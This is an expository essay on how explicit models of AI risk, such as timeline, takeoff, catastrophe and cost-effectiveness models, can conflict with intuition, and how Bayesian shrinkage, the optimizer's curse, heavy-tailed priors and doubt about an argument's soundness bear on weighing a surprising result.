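# When a formal model of AI risk contradicts intuition

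## What explicit models of AI risk are and how they clash with intuition

An explicit model of AI risk is a calculation about the future of AI whose makers have written down its inputs, structure and output so that others can check them. Researchers build such models to estimate when very capable AI will arrive, how fast it could then improve, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and how much preventing one is worth. Regulators have started to ask for them too. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced systems to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

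Some of these models produce results that their own makers find hard to believe, usually because the results conflict with their intuition. Intuition here means a judgement that a person reaches without being able to fully state the steps, whether it comes from expertise, common sense or gut feeling.

### Four kinds of model

A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a stated level of ability. It takes trends in computing power, algorithms and AI performance, along with a guess at what performance would count as reaching that level, and produces a range of dates with a probability for each.

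In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a timeline model simple enough to calculate by hand. It is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put present uplift at 2. He also guessed that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that at an uplift of 20 a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. To reach that point, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is roughly 21 months. A critic can dispute any of the three numbers, or the assumption that the doubling time stays fixed.

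Larger timeline models use other measures, including time horizon and effective compute. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, so ten times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient is a thirtyfold increase. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolated time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to fully automate coding, whereas the Bio Anchors report (2020) based its compute requirement on comparisons with the human brain.

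A takeoff model estimates how fast AI improves once AI does much of the research. The modeller specifies how strongly better AI speeds up research and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The model then produces a growth curve or the time between two milestones.

Models of the probability of catastrophe break a disaster into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a method for estimating risk from how often a given chain of events starts, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. A regulator or developer can then compare the estimate with the most risk it is willing to tolerate.

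Finally, a cost-effectiveness estimate gives the expected good done per unit of money spent. It calculates a price per life or a recommended budget from the size of a risk, the amount by which spending reduces it and the value of what is at stake. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the values that American agencies already place on a life, which make avoiding a 1% chance of death worth about $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, these values justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting the welfare of future generations.

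### A life for $125

Most cost-effectiveness estimates use expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a grant of $1 million cuts the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive by one in a million. In expectation, the grant saves 8,000 lives (8 billion × 1/1,000,000), at $125 each.

The arithmetic is correct, but many readers will still balk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) pointed out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, with near certainty. At that price, $1 million saves 200 people. The catastrophe grant looks forty times better, yet it has a 999,999 in a million chance of saving no one, and nobody could tell afterwards whether it had saved anyone.

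The cost per life also depends on the assumed "one in a million". If the true figure is one in a billion, saving a life costs $125,000, and no experiment could tell the two figures apart. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an actual estimate of this kind, assumed that $1 billion a year buys a reduction in risk of about 1.3 in a million. That is roughly the same reduction as in the invented example, for a thousand times the money. The paper's mean estimate was $9,200 per year of life saved. Its author warned that reasonable changes to the shape of the probability distributions could shift that mean by a factor of about two, and called the model's limitations "nigh-innumerable".

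A reader who balks may object that the price is too good to be true, that the key number is a guess, or that it is wrong to pass over 200 people for the sake of a tiny chance. Separating these objections helps because they call for different answers.

### What people mean by intuition

Herbert Simon, who studied chess masters, defined intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. In experts, this kind of intuition can be very good. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not explain how at first, but researchers identified the cues by asking them about particular incidents. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

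As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Yet his feeling of insight was as strong as ever. He and Klein, who had started from opposing views of intuition, agreed that an intuition deserves trust to the extent that the setting is predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Perhaps no one has had that chance with the arrival of transformative AI.

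General common sense is knowledge of how the world tends to go that requires no special training. For example, fast-growing industries tend to level off, most predictions of upheaval fail, and bargains are seldom as good as they look. Much of this knowledge can go into a model as a prior, the probability distribution a person holds before considering the model's output. A donor who believes that saving a life nearly always costs thousands of dollars, and who regards "one in a million" as largely guesswork, will not simply accept the $125 estimate. The noisier the estimate, the further the donor will move it towards the prior, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage.

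A person's gut feelings can differ from their own stated beliefs. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) recalls finding the argument for AI risk strong enough to take seriously while feeling little about it. When he asked someone how to picture an AI killing people, the reply was "whirling knives". He met many others who were convinced by the argument but didn't feel it in their gut. At the time, he took this mismatch as a sign that he should be more sceptical of the argument. He still thinks a gut reaction can be an important signal, but he now gives this one less weight because feelings respond to what is concrete and nearby. For example, recruits may know that some of their friends will die in a war but not take it in until they reach the trenches.

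Intuitive forecasts are sometimes less cautious than a model's. Kokotajlo, for example, intuitively expected full automation of coding sooner than the December 2025 model predicted. Experts' intuitions also differ widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers who estimated the risk directly gave a median of 5%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Almost any model of catastrophe will therefore contradict some of these researchers' intuitions and agree with others'.

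Intuitions also differ in what they are about. "AI will not replace programmers by 2028" is a factual intuition, and events will settle it. "Nobody should let 200 people die for a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone" is a moral intuition, and a person can hold it while accepting every number in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, take up a conflict of the moral sort. A prominent argument for preventing catastrophes appeals to the interests of all future generations, and it implies that people alive now should reduce the risk even at extreme cost to themselves. Shulman and Thornley reply that the argument "overshoots", and that democratic governments therefore cannot use it to guide policy. Their objection would stand even if every probability in the argument were right. (They still want much more spending on catastrophic risks, and argue that standard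 cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify it.)

### Where the clash arises

Sometimes a reader accepts a model's logic but rejects one of its inputs. The usual check is a sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller varies each input to see how much the output changes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's model because one of its 33 inputs, which governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could shift the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In response, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built a model with eight inputs that doesn't use time horizons. Rejecting an input matters only if changing it would noticeably change the output, even when the reader is right to reject it.

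Changing a model's inputs cannot resolve a disagreement about its structure. Ord (2026) gives an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Many takeoff models assume that an AI's capability A improves at a rate proportional to A raised to some power r. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is even slightly above 1, capability reaches infinity on a particular date. If the rate is instead proportional to A × log(A), growth still outruns every exponential, but capability never becomes infinite at any date. The infinity therefore comes from the modeller's choice of equation. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in it literally. People in the field typically expect the equation to stop fitting reality before that date, and a model can be useful over the range where it does fit.

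*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on how effective altruists reason, extends the concern about model structure. It makes sense for a poker player to calculate the odds of an opponent's hand, but someone who has never heard of a card game would do better to ask what is going on, because any probabilities they assigned would cover the wrong set of possibilities. The essay suggests that many disputes about AI forecasts seem to be about numbers but are really about which possibilities to include. Unlike a wrong input value, a model error is a fault in the model's theory, structure or calculation, so a sensitivity analysis that varies only the inputs will not find it.

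People can also object to a model's output without faulting any particular step. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project thought the model's probabilities of automated coding, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, felt "too confident" and cut them to 60% and 80%. Similarly, a shopper charged $900 for one bag of groceries can tell that something is wrong without finding the mistaken line on the bill, though the shopper has seen many grocery bills before.

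### What can give way

The modeller may change the model, ideally by finding the fault that prompted the intuition. Or the person may change their mind. After noticing the clash described above, Kokotajlo decided that his intuitions were probably wrong and moved his forecast most of the way to the model's later dates.

An override falls between these. A person replaces or adjusts a model's output but leaves the model as it is. The AI Futures Project publishes both the output and each author's all-things-considered forecast, which adjusts the output for what the model leaves out. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, moved his median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data that it did not represent. Keeping the two figures separate lets anyone check whether the adjustment helped once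 the outcome is known.

People can believe a model's result and still not act on it. A donor might accept the figure of $125 and still pay for malaria nets, because the donor values certainty, has made promises, or is spending other people's money. Professional grantmakers who take expected value seriously seldom let an explicit calculation decide. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* reports that the Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with the long-term future, used rough calculations for only a minority of its grants, and that Open Philanthropy divides its money among several worldviews instead of maximising a single total. Effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument beyond a certain degree of strangeness "stepping off the Crazy Train". The essay defends the practice wherever people have no reason to trust that their list of possibilities is good enough for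 the calculation to mean anything. People can also act on a result they think is probably wrong, as when they buy insurance against it. Whether people act on a model is therefore weak evidence of whether they believe it.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence on when to trust an explicit model over a conflicting intuition, and when to do the reverse, comes from cases where both a model and a person's judgment were used to forecast the same thing and the outcome is now known. Where people adjusted a model's forecasts, the test is whether the adjusted forecasts were more accurate than the originals, averaged over all the adjustments. Including every adjustment matters because people remember the formulas that failed absurdly and the hunches that proved right, and forget the rest. A correct doubt about a forecast also counts for more if a reviewer later found an error that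 had pushed the forecast in the direction the doubter suspected, because the doubt is then less likely to have been right by chance.

Much of what these models estimate will never be tested against outcomes. Nobody will observe, for example, whether a grant lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million. The evidence has to come indirectly from how well similar models and judges have done on questions with known answers, and from what probability theory implies about how much a surprising result should change the view of someone who has reasons to doubt it. Moral intuitions have no forecasting record. People can only compare an intuition with their other moral judgements and see whether they still hold it once they clearly understand what is at stake.

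The strength of an intuition is weak evidence that it is right, since Kahneman and Klein found that subjective confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy. The amount of detail in a model is also weak evidence that the model is right, since a calculation with 33 inputs can still depend mostly on one guess.

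## How probability theory weighs a surprising result

### An estimate as a noisy measurement

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that donors should treat an estimate of a grant's value as a measurement with some error in it, and combine it with what they already know about what grants usually achieve. He was objecting to the way some donors multiply several rough guesses together to estimate a grant's value, which can produce a very high figure. These donors know the figure is unreliable, but they treat it as the expected value because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high.

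Most people do this with restaurant reviews. Few would choose a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, did the same with a formula that in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews scored about 4.0, and one with a hundred scored about 4.9.

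Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, derived a more general formula for GiveWell. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀. The model's estimate is m₁, and its error is also normal, with standard deviation s₁. Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves together at every point, and the product of two bell curves is another bell curve, the posterior. Its mean and variance are:

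mean = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) ÷ (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

variance = 1 ÷ (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by its precision, 1/s². Halving an estimate's error quadruples its weight. In Amodei's example, men's heights have a mean of 69 inches and a standard deviation of 3, and the measuring method's error has a standard deviation of 30. If Allan measures 100 inches and Bob measures 20, the best estimates of their heights are 69.3 and 68.5.

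The cost-effectiveness of grants varies by large factors, so a logarithmic scale is easier to use. On a base-10 scale, 0 is a typical grant, 1 is ten times better and 4 is 10,000 times better. A prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 puts about two-thirds of grants between a tenth of typical and ten times typical. If a model estimates one grant at 4 and its error has a standard deviation of 2, the estimate's precision (1 divided by the variance) is ¼, compared with 1 for the prior. The posterior mean on the log scale is then (4 × ¼) ÷ (1 + ¼) = 0.8. If the error's standard deviation is 0.5, the model's precision is 4 and the posterior mean is (4 × 4) ÷ (1 + 4) = 3.2.

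| Standard deviation of the model's error | Posterior on the log scale | Median, compared with a typical grant | Mean, compared with a typical grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | about 6 times better | about 53 times better |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | about 1,600 times better | about 2,700 times better |

The same figure of 10,000 shrinks by a factor of about 1,600 in one case and about 6 in the other. This is why Karnofsky objected to donors multiplying an estimate by 10% or 1% to be safe when it seems too optimistic. A flat discount doesn't depend on how noisy the estimate is or how far it lies from the prior.

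The median and the mean differ so much in the noisy case because the posterior is lopsided once it is converted back from logarithms. Its standard deviation on the log scale is √0.8, or about 0.89. The mean is the median multiplied by exp((ln 10)² × 0.8 ÷ 2), which is about 8.3, and 6.3 × 8.3 is about 53. Half of that mean comes from the 2% chance that the grant is more than about 440 times better than typical. Two people could therefore hold exactly the same beliefs while one calls the grant "probably about six times better" and the other "worth 53 times as much in expectation". A forecaster would usually want the first number, and a donor maximising expected value would want the second, which depends on the part of the distribution that is hardest to check. (It is an easy distinction to miss. A commenter, Guy Srinivasan, pointed out that Amodei's notes had treated the median of the error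 as its mean. Srinivasan redid the calculation and found that the general conclusion survived.)

Shrinkage can even give a larger claim a smaller posterior mean. Suppose, on an ordinary scale this time, that the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the error in an estimate of X has standard deviation X. The posterior mean is then X ÷ (X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. Karnofsky used this result to answer Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger makes an enormous threat with no evidence behind it. The result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim.

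### Why the best-looking option disappoints

The argument so far concerns a single estimate. Donors and planners usually compare several estimates and pick the highest. This creates a further problem, which Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and an analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose error was positive. This average overestimate rises to 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. On the log scale used above, if the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the best-looking of ten typical grants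 would on average appear about three orders of magnitude better than typical.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the expected disappointment is never negative. In what follows, C is the chosen option and B is the truly best option.

1. The disappointment is C's estimate minus C's true value. Since B's true value is at least as high as C's, this is at least C's estimate minus B's true value.
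2. C has the highest estimate, so that difference is at least B's estimate minus B's true value.
3. B's estimate is unbiased, so the last difference averages zero. The disappointment must therefore average zero or more.

The problem shrinks when the options' true values differ. With three options whose true values are −1, 0 and 1, an analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original article gave 0.22, which overstated how much the problem shrinks. A reader, Tim Nieman, noticed that the numbers looked wrong, and in a 2007 correction Smith and Winkler traced them to an error in their simulation.

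It also shrinks when the options share their errors. If two estimates are always too high together or too low together, picking the higher one does not favour a lucky error. Several AI safety grants might all depend on the same guess about the probability of catastrophe. A mistake in that guess does little to change how the grants compare with each other, but it can badly distort how any of them compares with malaria nets.

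*The optimizer's curse* (2026), by a statistician who had independently worked on the same effect, stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't make the decision bad. That holds when all the estimates are equally noisy and the options share a prior, because shrinkage then leaves their order unchanged. It can fail when the noise differs. Suppose one grant has an estimate of 2 (100 times typical) with an error of 0.5, and another has an estimate of 4 with an error of 2. Shrinkage moves the first to 1.6, or about 40 times typical, and the second to 0.8, or about 6 times. The grant that looked a hundred times worse is now ahead, even if the donor compares means (about 68 against 53).

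Like Karnofsky, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior before ranking. Someone who does this correctly doesn't need to discount the top estimate further for having been selected, because the posterior for a grant is the same whether a donor studied it alone or found it at the top of a list. Senn (2008) discusses this as Dawid's selection paradox, since many people feel that selection ought to matter. But how well the method works depends on how good the prior is.

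Choosing by gut feeling doesn't avoid the problem either. *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) describes a donor who compares charities by how good each one feels, and notes that this too involves uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best. Readers of AI forecasts face the same problem because startling models attract more attention than dull ones. A reader who has heard of a model because its result was startling should suspect that errors in the model helped to produce that result.

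### When the prior and the model disagree widely

The precision-weighted formula gives a strange result when the prior and the model conflict severely. Suppose the prior is centered on 0 and the model's estimate is 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The formula puts the posterior at 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, the same standard deviation it would give if the two had agreed. Yet 5 is almost impossible under both the prior and the model.

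This happens because the normal distribution has thin tails, which make very large errors so rare that they can be ignored. A distribution with heavier tails makes such errors more likely. Ten units from the centre, a standard normal curve has fallen to about 2 × 10⁻²² of its peak height, while a Cauchy curve, which is also bell-shaped, has fallen only to about one hundredth. Replacing either or both of the normal curves with a Cauchy curve gives very different answers to the same conflict.

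| Prior centred on 0 | Model's error, estimate of 10 | Most probable value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5 |
| Cauchy | Normal | 9.8 |
| Normal | Cauchy | 0.2 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | Two equal peaks, at 0.1 and 9.9 |

When the two sources disagree widely, probability theory discounts the one with the heavier tail. A wide disagreement means that at least one source contains a large error, and it is more likely to be the one in which large errors are more common. Dawid set out conditions for this discounting in 1973, and O'Hagan developed the theory from 1979 onwards. O'Hagan and Pericchi review the formal proofs in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. They caution that the proofs fall far short of covering models as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

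The theorem doesn't establish which tail is heavier. *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) describes how statisticians choose heavy tails so that conflicts resolve in favour of the source they find more credible. For example, Gagnon (2021) studies heavy-tailed priors in regression, which favour the data when prior information conflicts with them. Favouring the data is natural when they are actual observations. The output of an AI risk model is calculated partly from guesses, so there is less reason to favour it in the same way.

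Applying this result requires asking how the model and the intuition could each be wildly wrong. A model can be off by a factor of a million if it multiplies many uncertain inputs or if its answer depends on the form of one equation. A shopper's sense of what groceries cost can't be that far off, but when an intuition is about an event with no precedent, it can be wildly wrong too, and then both tails are heavy. The two peaks in the table describe this case well, because either the model or the intuition is badly mistaken and an answer halfway between them has little support from either. It is therefore better to look for the mistake than to average.

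Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the charity-advice group Giving What We Can, objected to Karnofsky's prior in the comments on GiveWell's post. He agreed with adjusting estimates but not always with the shape of the prior. Ord argued that the log-normal distribution (normal on the log scale) is only an approximation even for health programmes in poor countries, because some programmes do net harm and others save nearly as much money as they cost, which makes their cost-effectiveness arbitrarily high. Karnofsky answered that most of his argument did not depend on the exact shape.

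The shape of the prior matters a good deal for extreme claims. If the share of grants better than some level v falls in proportion to 1/v, a power law, then an estimate with an error of 0.5 on the log scale shrinks by a factor of just under 4, however large it is. Under the log-normal prior used earlier, the same estimate loses a fifth of its logarithm, so a claim of 100 million times typical shrinks by a factor of 40, and larger claims shrink by more. *On priors*, a discussion of how to compare charities, mentions calculating results under both kinds of prior to see whether the conclusions change.

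Heavy tails can also come from the possibility that a model is broken. The model that puts a grant at 4 with an error of 0.5 might, for example, have a 10% chance of containing a serious fault, in which case its error is 4. Under the log-normal prior, hardly any grants are that good, so a sound model would hardly ever produce a 4, while a faulty one often would. Bayes' rule therefore raises the probability of a fault from 10% to about 92%, purely because the answer is surprising. The median estimate drops from about 1,600 times typical to about twice typical. The mean drops only to about 240 times typical, because there is still an 8% chance that the model is sound. So a model's result can affect what a person ought to do even if they are right to think the model is probably broken.

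### The chance that the argument is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give a simpler way to allow for a faulty argument when a claim is about the probability of a single event. They consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and argue that this figure is actually the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound.

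Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument's being sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the probability of X is the probability of X and A together plus the probability of X and not-A together. By the definition of conditional probability, the first of these is P(X|A)P(A) and the second is P(X|not A)P(not A). Hence:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes about one in a billion to the probability of catastrophe, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

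The guess that the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand can be compared with a statistical study of biomedical papers that Ord and colleagues cite. The study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this range is closer to a lower bound on the share that are flawed, although physics papers may be more reliable than medical ones.

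They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculation, any of which can fail:

- Lord Kelvin's theory failed. He calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat inside it.
- The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
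- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error: one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

The probability that an argument is sound is P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C), where T means the theory is adequate, M means the model is adequate and C means the calculation is correct. Calculation errors are common. Hospital staff give the wrong dose roughly 1–2% of the time, and about 11% of the statistical results in one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Ord and colleagues settle on one in a thousand as a reasonable error rate for each simple calculation in a risk assessment.

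### The collider test

They tried the formula on particle physics. Some people had worried that very high-energy particle collisions might create a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the reported risk.

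The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed report, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and got an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

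A disaster at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva would kill at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then the probability that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is flawed, must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Ord and colleagues granted that the argument might have only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The probability of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument for so low a figure. They concluded that the existing safety report should not be treated as final.

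They did admire the structure of its black-hole analysis, in which each argument covers some of the cases where the one before it fails. The first argument was that black holes would decay almost at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and we would already know from cosmic rays that charged ones are harmless. If that argument also failed, the survival of dense stars would rule out any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly.

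The weak point in this test is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in the argument is not reason alone to expect disaster, and a physicist could reasonably put the figure far below 0.15%. If it were one in a billion, allowing for a flawed argument would not change the original estimate of one in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that this figure is the hardest to estimate. They also address the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it. The Large Hadron Collider has been running since 2009 without causing a disaster, but that hardly settles the matter, since even with a risk of one in 10,000 there would nearly always have been no disaster.

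### Doubt lowers high estimates too

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe. The formula is a weighted average, so P(X) always lies between P(X|A) and P(X|not A). Doubt raises an estimate of one in a billion because nearly any alternative is higher. As Ord and colleagues point out, it also lowers an extremely high estimate, because nearly any alternative is lower. If a model puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.9%, but there is an even chance that the model is unsound and the probability is then 5%, the combined figure is about 52%. Middling estimates usually move less.

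The forecaster who found the AI Futures Project's probabilities of automated coding too confident cut one from 70% to 60% and another from nearly 90% to 80%. The formula gives almost exactly those cuts for someone who thinks the model has an 80% chance of being sound and would put the probabilities at 20% and 40% if it isn't. Writing the adjustment this way expresses a feeling as numbers that other people can dispute.

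Karnofsky and Ord disagreed about one use of this kind of reasoning. *Probing the Improbable* applies its formula to itself and concludes that, even with a 90% chance that its method is wrong, a reported risk of one in a billion should still rise to about one in 10 million. Karnofsky thought this way of allowing for error made aggressive claims look cautious. If a donor gives a model's claim of X a fixed 0.01% chance of being right, the expected value is still 0.0001X, so a large enough X will outweigh any other consideration. Ord replied that the paper's approach is consistent with Bayesian probability under a prior that is neither normal nor log-normal.

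The dispute is about whether, and how fast, the chance of a claim being right should fall as the claim gets bigger. With a thin-tailed prior, that chance falls faster than the claim grows, so absurdly large claims carry little weight. This does not hold for a prior with a heavy enough tail. A fixed discount is hard to defend when X has no limit, since a claim of a trillion lives is surely less likely to be right than a claim of a thousand. It is easier to defend in the collider case, where the worst possible outcome is known and only its probability is in question.

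### The prior is an intuition as well

A critic can object that this only moves the intuition into the prior. Someone who distrusts a model chooses a sceptical prior, applies the formula and gets back the distrust they started with. Karnofsky largely accepts that the prior rests on intuition. He doubts that anyone can formally justify a prior for charity, since it is unclear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with everything people do for others. He thinks his intuition draws on more information than he could write down, but admits that it may also reflect what he wants to believe. He says he trusts his intuitions more than his mathematical framework.

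The choice can make a large difference. David Barry, another commenter on Karnofsky's post, took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it came from the top 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, the average charity on the log scale saves a life for about $4,500, but if they span only one, that cost is about $260.

Still, the formula shows when the choice of prior matters. In the worked example, suppose a second donor has a prior with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. For the model with an error of 0.5, the posterior median rises from about 1,600 times typical to about 5,800. For the model with an error of 2, it rises from about 6 times to 100. The two donors could narrow the first gap by improving the model. To narrow the second, they would do better to debate the prior, which they can do with evidence such as how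 well earlier estimates of the same kind held up. Soon after Karnofsky's post, GiveWell reported in *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* that a leading collection of cost-effectiveness figures for aid programmes contained serious faults. That supported his scepticism about rough estimates in global health, though it is much weaker evidence about estimates of AI risk.

A more technical objection is that the formula treats the prior and the model as independent, and often they aren't. The modeller may have picked the inputs by feel, or adjusted the model until its answer looked reasonable. The model then already contains the modeller's intuition, so shrinking it towards that intuition counts the intuition twice. If an intuition has an error of 1 and a model has an error of 2, the model should get a fifth of the weight when the errors are independent, but none when their correlation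 is 0.5. Agreement between the two is also weak evidence when their errors are correlated, because both may be wrong for the same reason.

Karnofsky therefore gives more weight to a conclusion that several unrelated lines of analysis support, a preference he later developed into what he calls cluster thinking. In Ord and colleagues' terms, a second argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed, most of all when its flaws are independent of the first one's. A second AI risk model that uses the first one's data and assumptions adds little, even if its makers check the arithmetic carefully. For high-stakes risk assessments, Ord and colleagues suggest appointing two teams, one to estimate the risk objectively and the other to argue as hard as it can that the danger is real.

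## Arguments for trusting intuition and arguments for trusting the model

We can use Bayes' rule to weigh a model against an intuition only after judging how likely each is to be badly wrong. Much of the philosophical argument is about how to make that judgement.

### One argument read in two directions

The argument that a grant can save a life for $125 has two premises. The first is that if $1 million lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, it saves a life for every $125 in expectation. The second is that $1 million does lower the risk by that much. A donor who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion, an inference called modus ponens. But a donor who is certain that nobody can save a life so cheaply can keep the first premise and conclude that the second is false, which is modus tollens. Gwern's *One Man's Modus Ponens* describes modus tollens as a kind of reductio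 ad absurdum, in which a proof of something false shows that one of its premises is false.

*One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens* (Williamson 2022) explains why logic can't settle which of the two readings is right. If we rewrite the conditional premise as "if the grant doesn't save lives at $125 each, it doesn't lower the risk by one in a million", the backward argument has the same form as the forward one. Adding probabilities doesn't help. If the conditional is certain, a factual premise that is 90% likely makes the conclusion at least 90% likely, but a conclusion that is 90% likely to be false also makes the factual premise at least 90% likely to be false.

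Logic limits how much a person can doubt a conclusion while accepting the premises it follows from. The conclusion must be at least as probable as the premises all being true together. If a reader gives each of five premises a probability of 95%, the chance that at least one is false is at most 25%, so the conclusion must be at least 75% likely. A reader who puts the conclusion at 10% needs at least 90 percentage points of doubt across the five premises, or 18 points each on average. Moderate doubt about each premise can therefore be enough to reject the conclusion, so a person can reasonably disbelieve an argument without being able to say where it goes wrong.

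The best-known example of reading an argument backward, from a rejected conclusion to a rejected premise, is the reply to scepticism that philosophers often attribute to G. E. Moore. A sceptic argues that nobody can know they aren't a disembodied soul hallucinating a world, so nobody can know they have hands. Moore held up his hands, and thought it more reasonable to believe he had them than to believe any premise of the sceptic's argument.

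Comparing confidence in this way works for hands, which everyone can see, but less well where intuitions differ, because each side can reasonably deny the other's. Williamson argues that a neutral third party needs public justification, which is support available to everyone in the debate and objective enough to favour one side. Mathematicians have this in their proofs, but AI forecasters have it for only some inputs, such as past growth in computing power. Williamson also warns that a premise that looks harmless can contain a contentious claim. In Kokotajlo's pocket calculation, for example, the result depends heavily on the harmless-looking assumption of a fixed doubling time.

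### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

Moral philosophers mostly handle such conflicts through reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant arguments and theories. Nelson Goodman described how people justify a rule of reasoning by checking that it fits the inferences they accept, and an inference by checking that it fits their rules. John Rawls gave the method its name and applied it to justice.

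Rawls started only from considered judgements, which a person makes when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. These conditions would exclude many reactions to AI. Even the judgements that meet them are "provisional fixed points", which a person may later give up for a principle that better explains the rest of their views.

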